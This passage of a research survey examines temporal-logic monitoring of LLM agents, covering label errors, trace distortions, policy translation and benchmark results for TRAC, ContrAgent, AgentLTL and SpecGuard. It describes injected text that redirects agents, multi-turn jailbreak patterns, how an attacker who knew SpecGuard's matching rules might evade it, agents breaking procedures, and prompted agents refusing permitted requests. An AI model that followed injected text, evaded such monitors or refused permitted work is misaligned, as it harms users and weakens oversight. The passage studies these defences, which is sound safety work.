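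Without an attacker, the weak and strong versions of the proposition gave identical verdicts, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference. Anyone defining a proposition therefore has to consider who can make it true.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that agent software record twelve fields for each event. The table groups the fields by the kinds of rules that need them.

| Fields | Rules that need them |
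|---|---|
| tool, action, object, recipient | rules about particular orders or payees |
| approval_id | a separate approval for each refund |
| timestamp | deadlines in minutes or hours |
| actor, session_id | rules that cover several agents or sessions |
| state_before, state_after | rules about conditions, such as maintenance mode being off at the end |
| source, trust_domain | rules about where a value came from |

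Most of this information is available when the agent calls a tool, so recording it takes little extra work. However, an approval field stays empty if the user never gets a chance to approve. The list also has no field for whether or how a session ended, which an auditor needs to judge R2.

### How labelling errors add up

Suppose a labeller wrongly reports p at 1% of the steps where p is false, and its errors are independent. If p never occurs in n steps, the probability of at least one false report is

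1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a labeller wrongly reports p at 1% of the steps where p is false, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false report is 9.6% over 10 such steps, 63.4% over 100 and 99.3% over 500. A single false report permanently violates G ¬p and permanently satisfies F p. If p means "the agent reveals customer data", the violation of G ¬p is a false alarm. If p means "the agent has resolved the customer's request", the satisfaction of F p is false reassurance, and the monitor may stop checking the session before the request is resolved. To keep the probability below 5% over 100 steps, the labeller could make at most about one false report in 2,000 steps.

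Misses do not accumulate in this way. If p occurs once and the labeller misses 1% of real occurrences, the probability of missing it is 1% however long the session is. For long sessions, a labeller therefore needs a much lower rate of false reports than of misses. Under other rules, the effect of an error can be temporary, as with R2, where a falsely reported refund stops mattering at the next confirmation.

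In practice, errors are often not independent. The keyword program of Kekatos and colleagues made systematic mistakes, so if it misclassified a tool, the label was wrong every time an agent called that tool. Such errors affect every session that uses the tool, rather than building up gradually over a session.

Alamdari and colleagues use a version of TRAC that restarts the formula after each final verdict, so that one wrong label doesn't fix the verdict permanently. As printed, the algorithm restarts after "satisfied" as well as after "violated", which changes the meaning of R1. On T1, the approval satisfies R1 and the formula restarts. The refund then counts as a violation because no approval has occurred since the restart, so R1 in effect bans refunds. Restarting only after violations would avoid this, as would using a proposition for "an approval is on record", which stays true after the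 approval.

### Noisy traces

The trace can also contain errors before anyone labels it. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* introduces EDMon, a logic for reasoning about monitors that receive a distorted trace. The logic has four basic kinds of distortion, which can be combined or repeated. The table shows how one distortion can change the verdicts on T1. When T1 is a complete session, it satisfies R1, R2 and R3 (the action after a refund is a log entry).

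| Distortion | Change to the trace | Possible effect on T1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stutter | one step appears twice | a repeated refund breaks R3; R1 and R2 stay true |
| Loss | one step is missing | a missing approval breaks R1, a missing confirmation R2, and a missing log entry R3 |
| Reordering | two neighbouring steps change places | refund before approval breaks R1 and R3; R2 stays true |
| Corruption | a different set of propositions replaces a step's own | any of the three rules can fail |

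A labelling error is a corruption in this sense. A stutter could occur if the software records a call again when retrying it. Distortions can also hide violations. For example, if the agent pays a refund and then obtains approval, swapping the two steps in the trace makes R1 appear satisfied.

A property is immune to a distortion if the distortion never changes whether the property holds. The framework treats immunity separately from whether a monitor that receives the distorted trace can still be trusted to check the property. Formulas without X, such as R1 and R2, are immune to stutter because repeating a step does not change the order of events. EDMon distorts only the observed prefix and leaves the future unchanged. It shows which errors are possible but not how likely they are, so a company would still have to measure error rates.

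### Translating a written policy

Most companies will start from a policy in ordinary language, which a person or a language model must translate into formulas. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that current models did this well for most of the requirements tested, given only a few examples in the prompt. The errors were concentrated in a few requirements, including one for which several models often reversed the "if … then". Models did best when each phrase corresponded directly to an operator or a proposition, even if people had rated the requirement as hard.

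*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports two other errors, which GPT-4o made on aerospace requirements. In one, it left out the F that gives a navigation system time to produce its output. In the other, it left out an implication, and its later attempts built on the faulty formula. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand LTL, lists missing parentheses among their errors. It also suggests that some participants may have thought a formula could skip the beginning of a trace. Someone who believed that could easily leave out an outer G.

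Short test traces can catch many of these errors. The table applies the errors to R2 and evaluates each resulting formula on T1 to T4, treated as complete sessions.

| Error | Formula | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | G(refund → F confirm) | true | false | false | false |
| "Eventually" left out | G(refund → confirm) | false | false | false | false |
| "And" instead of "if … then" | G(refund ∧ F confirm) | false | false | false | false |
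| Implication reversed | G(confirm → F refund) | false | true | true | true |
| Outer G left out | refund → F confirm | true | true | true | false |

T1 reveals three of the four errors, and T2 reveals the missing G, so a test set needs sessions that should fail as well as sessions that should pass. Similarly, the benchmark in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) supplies example traces with each formula. It also tests separately whether a translator can replace phrases with propositions and whether it can find the right temporal structure. The benchmark exposed significant weaknesses in translators that had seemed reliable, although all its formulas come from 43 templates.

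Other checks are easier to automate but weaker. *LTLGuard* (2026), a translation system for small language models, scores valid syntax separately from correct meaning, since a formula can be well formed and still wrong. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) kept only satisfiable and non-trivial formulas in its benchmark of 897. The same filter would help with a company's rules, but it would accept the reversed version of R2, because some traces satisfy that version and others don't.

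ContrAgent translates each formula back into ordinary language for a person to review. The reviewer can catch a reversed implication this way, but is less likely to catch a mistake about the last step. "The action after a refund must be a log entry" describes R3 whether it uses X or Xw, and the two versions differ only if the session ends directly after the refund. The written policy is often just as unclear about that case, so someone has to ask the company what it wants. They can show it T3 (approve, refund) and ask whether a session may end there.

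Comparing a translation with a reference formula can miss the same mistake if done with a tool for ordinary LTL, where the two versions of R3 are equivalent.

Some policies are too vague for any of these checks to settle. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a rule that agents must always greet customers warmly before continuing. A formula can easily express the order using a proposition *warm greeting*, but the labeller must still decide what counts as warm. They also note that such choices determine whose interests a rule protects. A company might accept any greeting that contains the customer's name, and its monitor would then report full compliance even if customers found the agent rude.

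## How well has temporal monitoring of LLM agents worked in experiments?

Researchers have tested temporal monitors for finding violations in finished logs, preventing violations during a run, and supplying a reward for training. The monitors usually did better than the alternatives. However, almost all the rules tested concerned order, counts and limits, and few were like R2 (every refund is eventually confirmed).

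### Auditing finished logs

The simplest alternative to a temporal monitor is to give a language model the log and the rules and ask it to list the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared this approach with TRAC, which uses a language model to label each step, progresses an LTL formula through the labels, and outputs LTL3 verdicts. According to their theorem, a final verdict from TRAC is never wrong if the labels are perfect. The verdict may come late because TRAC omits satisfiability checks.

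The logs came from agents in three simulated environments, where they delivered 20 packages by truck, cooked a meal, or used a thermometer in a science experiment. The agents were given the rules but sometimes broke them. The trucks had 27 rules, cooking had four, and the experiment had five. Typical rules were to deliver package 2 before package 1, examine an item in the step after taking it, and take the knife only if the agent uses it within four steps.

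TRAC had the highest F1 scores, which are high only if an auditor finds most violations and raises few false alarms. Even with a small model labelling the steps, it matched or beat the largest models working as judges. Giving the judges worked examples of each rule did not raise their scores to TRAC's level. Giving them correct labels for every step did not reliably help either, which suggests that they mainly had trouble relating events across steps.

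The answer key came from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels, so any mistake in a formula or in the algorithm counts in TRAC's favour. The printed algorithm may contain such a mistake, because it restarts a formula after "satisfied". For example, a rule in the science environment requires the agent to measure a substance's temperature before putting it into a box. If the experiments used the algorithm as printed, and the label for measuring is true only at the step of the measurement, the key marks the later boxing as a violation even though the agent measured first, and a judge that applied the rule correctly would lose points.

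A second experiment tested only how well the judges understood order. The models read lists of invented observations, such as a red oval beside a deer, and decided whether a complete trace satisfied a formula. Half of the traces did. The simple formula, F(A ∧ X F B), means that A occurs and B occurs at some later step. As the distance between A and B grew from 1 to 1,000 steps, smaller models began to fail at about 10 steps and fell almost to chance, while frontier models stayed accurate. With a formula that allowed 16 alternative sequences of events, the frontier models also became less accurate. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules grew to 20, and as each step described more objects. Neither more precise wording nor adding the LTL formula to the prompt reliably helped.

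Alamdari and colleagues did not run TRAC on these traces because it makes no mistakes when the labels are correct. But the judges had no tools, and a model that can write and run a short program could evaluate both formulas exactly. Alamdari and colleagues leave monitors written by language models to future work.

Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent, which checks records without a language model, to audit the records in R-Judge. It found 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of the records it flagged were unsafe. Its F1 score was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for people. AgentAuditor, a language-model judge that retrieves similar past cases, did better than ContrAgent. ContrAgent's rules came from R-Judge's own list of risk types, so a company starting from a less suitable list should expect lower figures.

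Xiao and colleagues also audited customer-service sessions from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that scores only the final state of the database. They checked 37 policy rules that depend on tool names, arguments and the order of calls. Claude 3.7 reached the correct final state in all four attempts on 59.6% of retail tasks, 36.0% of airline tasks and 25.4% of telecom tasks, but on every one of those tasks it broke a rule in at least one attempt. Nearly all of these failures came from one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks with four correct and compliant attempts rises from zero to 59% in retail, 26% in airline and 19% in telecom.

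Some correct answers also lack any basis in the trace. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 Python projects. An answer counted as grounded if every name in it appeared in a file the agent had read. Under the default prompt, the two larger models gave correct but ungrounded answers in about half of their runs, and none of their correct answers were grounded. Across all three models, correctness fell from 52.0% on popular projects to 24.0% on obscure ones, which is consistent with the models answering from memory. A stricter prompt raised the share of grounded answers, but mostly by producing refusals, which count as grounded because they contain no names.

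### Gates in live tests and replays

The best evidence for using ContrAgent as a gate comes from SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven domains, each with a written procedure. In the table, success is the share of permitted requests that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden requests that it did not carry out. Every condition used Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks per domain.

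| Condition | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure and no guard | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The 32% figure is for an agent that had never seen the procedure, so the prompted agent is a fairer comparison. The prompted agent was too cautious and refused many requests that the procedure allowed. How often it did so depended strongly on the number of rules.

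| Rules per task | Prompt: success | Prompt: safety | ContrAgent: success | ContrAgent: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 87% | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| 3–4 | 62% | 98% | 77% | 100% |
| 5–6 | 73% | 83% | 86% | 100% |
| 7–9 | 48% | 90% | 83% | 92% |
| 10 or more | 18% | 84% | 100% | 100% |

With one or two rules, prompting was just as safe as ContrAgent, and the agent completed more tasks. ContrAgent did better with longer procedures. Xiao and colleagues did not test the two methods together, although a company would probably tell its agent the rules as well as enforce them.

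The 98% may also be optimistic, because the same rules missed about a quarter of the violations in recorded SOPBench sessions. In the recordings of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in the live test, they detected only 54.7% of violations. Xiao and colleagues do not explain why the live result was so much better.

The AgentDojo benchmark tests agents against planted text that tries to redirect them. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs and counted an attack as stopped if ContrAgent would have blocked one of its calls. The main rule blocks a call with side effects if its target, such as a payee, came from a tool's output and is not legitimate for the task. Across 22 models, this reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, using the benchmark's published figures for the other defences.

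| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Extra time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% | none |
| Repeating the user's request in the prompt | 27.8% | 85.5% | longer prompt |
| ContrAgent, general rules | 11.1% | 71.8% | 0.16 ms |
| Classifier for injected text | 7.95% | 41.9% | about 50 ms |
| Language model that removes unneeded tools | 6.84% | 71.8% | about 500 ms |
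| ContrAgent, rules learned from the attacks | 0.79% | 72.6% | 0.16 ms |

The last row is not a fair test, because Xiao and colleagues scored the rules on the same attacks they extracted them from. They call it an in-sample diagnostic. With general rules, ContrAgent was much faster than the tool-removing model but let more attacks through. Even the general rules used the benchmark's reference solutions to decide which targets were legitimate, and a company has no such solutions for its customers' requests. Of the attacks that got past ContrAgent, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so a gate on tool calls could not have stopped them.

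TRAC intervenes before a violation becomes certain. At each step, it samples possible continuations and estimates the probability of a violation within the next three steps. If the estimate is too high, it can choose the best of five new outputs, add the rule at risk to the prompt, or take the next action from a copy of the model instructed only to follow the rules. Across 40 runs per method, for every combination of model and environment, at least one of these interventions reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. Requiring only one of the three to work is a lenient standard, since a company has to pick an intervention beforehand. Alamdari and colleagues also deliberately chose models weak enough that violations would not be rare.

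### When enforcement makes answers worse

In AgentLTL, the framework of Elkoussy and Perez, each completed trace either satisfies or violates a formula. A procedure is a list of constraints κᵢ with weights wᵢ, and a trace's compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated constraints) / (total weight of all constraints).

If R1, R2 and R3 (with X) had weights 4, 3 and 3, T1 would score 1, T2 0.7, T3 0.4 and T4 0. When AgentLTL is used as a gate, it enforces only the constraints that have bad prefixes and evaluates the others at the end of the trace.

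The benchmark's tasks take 2 to 50 calls to artificial arithmetic tools and include loops, branches and lists. A program generates the correct solution to each task and derives constraints from it, such as the order of the calls and how often each tool must run. Elkoussy and Perez compared unguarded agents with agents behind one of two gates. *Block-and-warn* refuses a call that violates a constraint, but lets it through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. *Soft-block* refuses the repeated call too, and ends the run after three violations of the same constraint.

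| Model | Compliance, no gate | Compliance, block-and-warn | Correct answers, no gate | Correct answers, block-and-warn | Correct answers, soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
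| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. It also raised the average share of correct answers by about two percentage points, but only because two models made large gains. The other five gave fewer correct answers. Soft-block reduced correct answers for all seven.

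The results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro show how a gate can do harm. Without a gate, the model answered 94.4% of tasks correctly but followed the prescribed overall order in only 15.3% of the relevant checks. Elkoussy and Perez note that models sometimes issue calls in parallel when the procedure requires them in sequence. If those calls don't depend on each other, the answer is unaffected, so enforcing the order interrupts a run that was going well. For rule R1, the order itself matters, because a refund before approval is wrong even if the manager would have agreed. A specifier should therefore turn an order into a rule only if the company cares about the order for its own sake.

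### Compliance as a training reward

The same score can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. Because AgentLTL's constraints also require particular calls, an agent cannot earn a high score by doing nothing. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B on 300 short tasks. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from the answer, and a quarter from how closely the trace matched the correct solution.

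| Test tasks | Correct answers, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Average calls, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns absent from training | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 | 6.3 → 5.8 |
| Familiar patterns, new tool names | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 | 5.2 → 5.7 |
| Full benchmark | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 | 50.5 → 9.1 |

The gains on new patterns and tool names suggest that the model learned more than particular sequences of calls. They do not show that the compliance score caused the improvement, because the other two parts of the reward also favoured correct solutions and the paper reports no training run without the compliance score. The trained model still gave no correct answers on tasks that combine nested loops with branches.

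### Is the benefit due to the logic or to the propositions?

A monitor may beat its rivals because it combines events better, or because its propositions contain better information. SpecGuard, the detector of attempts to talk a chatbot into harmful help, allows a fairly clean test. It has ten forbidden patterns in LTLf, written with only F, X and the ordinary connectives. Four describe a single exchange, and the other six describe two consecutive exchanges. One of these, slightly abbreviated, is

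F(harmful-objective ∧ X(continuation ∧ assistance))

The pattern matches if the user states a harmful objective and, in the next exchange, asks the model to continue and receives substantial help. The enforced rule is the negation of this pattern, G(harmful-objective → Xw ¬(continuation ∧ assistance)), which is a safety property.

Li and colleagues compared SpecGuard with four guard models on 10,075 dialogues. They then removed the six patterns that span two exchanges, leaving the labels unchanged. The table gives F1 scores.

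| Dialogues | Best guard model | SpecGuard, single-exchange patterns | SpecGuard, all patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 0.759 | 0.975 | 0.981 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 0.652 | 0.899 | 0.942 |
| SafeMTData | 0.717 | 0.877 | 0.939 |

The patterns with X account for between 3% and 28% of SpecGuard's lead over the best guard model. They are still worth having, since on SafeMTData they detected 184 more attacks with five more false alarms. Most of the lead comes from the propositions and how the single-exchange patterns combine them. Some of these propositions describe earlier exchanges, such as whether the user has already established an objective, so the labels also carry information about the dialogue's history. The guard models judged each exchange separately, which put them at a disadvantage in dialogues where the attack is spread over several messages.

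SpecGuard's labels come from 58 fixed text-matching rules. Li and colleagues tested them on existing dialogue collections, so the attackers had no reason to avoid the wording they match. An attacker who knew the rules might be much harder to detect.

ContrAgent's results are similar. For each of 23 models on SOPBench, between 74% and 100% of the violations it caught were of rules about values and thresholds, such as a limit on an amount. On R-Judge, the generic approval rules of Kekatos and colleagues did far worse than ContrAgent's rules. Both studies used temporal logic, so most of the difference must come from the choice of rules and propositions.

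TRAC's comparison with language-model judges is the best evidence for the logic, since judges with perfect labels still made mistakes that a monitor would not. This supports checking the order of events with a program instead of a language model, but it does not show that the program needs temporal logic. A programmer could check most of these rules with a few stored bits and counters. Temporal logic gives every rule a precise meaning and makes it possible to test a rulebook for conflicts, but none of these experiments measured how much that helps.

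### How far have "eventually" rules been tested?

The next table compares the four systems with Agent-C and with the MonPoly replay study by Kekatos and colleagues.

| System | Logic and traces | Verdicts | At the end of the trace | Rules tested on agents or dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAC | LTL, infinite | three | open verdicts stay open | order, bans, counts, next-step duties, a four-step deadline |
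| ContrAgent | LTLf, finite | four per formula, reduced to three per contract | a separate end value | preconditions, thresholds, sources of values |
| AgentLTL | first-order LTL, finite | two | evaluates the constraints it could not enforce | order, number and arguments of calls |
| SpecGuard | LTLf with F and X, finite | two | nothing changes | forbidden combinations within one or two exchanges |
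| Agent-C | first-order formula, finite | whether a compliant continuation exists | records whether the trace complies | preconditions and checks on the tools' state |
| MonPoly replay | metric first-order temporal logic, rules about the past | violations at particular steps | nothing left to decide | earlier approval, known payees |

None of these studies reports how often agents met an open-ended obligation like R2, or whether a monitor made them more likely to do so. Alamdari and colleagues introduce their paper with such a rule, about paying invoices, but TRAC can never give a final verdict on it. They also tested judges on a rule of the same form, using invented observations, but those traces were complete and no monitor ran.

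ContrAgent supports rules like R2, but Xiao and colleagues don't report separate results for them. SpecGuard uses F only to search for forbidden patterns, so if a pattern is still incomplete when the dialogue ends, the dialogue hasn't broken that rule.

AgentLTL comes closest. Many of its constraints require the agent to make certain calls before it finishes, for example to process every item in a list. An agent that stops early violates these constraints at the end of the run, and its score falls. In the benchmark, however, Elkoussy and Perez express these requirements with ready-made tests on the whole trace, such as "the agent called this tool three times", rather than with the temporal operators F or G. Their gates also cannot block an omission. Block-and-warn lengthened the runs of models that tended to stop too soon, which suggests that feedback during a run can reduce omissions, but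 the paper does not measure this separately.

### Which results depend on the model?

Many of the tested models are now out of date. TRAC's experiments used GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and older or smaller models, and ContrAgent's live tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and a lighter version of it. AgentLTL's models are more recent, but developers have since replaced several of them too. This does not affect TRAC's soundness theorem or the meaning of a formula on a given trace, but some other results depend on the models tested. Newer judges may be able to track events that are much further apart, and Claude 3.7's tendency to write to the user while calling a tool may not carry over to newer models.

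Xiao and colleagues repeated SOPBench with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Safety fell from 94% to 45% with prompting but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. Success with ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%, because a gate can block a wrong call but can't make a weak model find the right one.

A gate has fewer violations to block when the model is stronger. In the sample of recorded SOPBench sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet committed 417 violations, GPT-5 committed 14 and o1 committed three. If a model rarely breaks a rule, unnecessary refusals matter more, as they did for Qwen3.5-397B, whose share of correct answers fell from 98.9% to 84.2% under block-and-warn. Elkoussy and Perez say they cannot yet predict when enforcement helps and when it hurts, so a company that changes its agent's model would have to measure the effect again.
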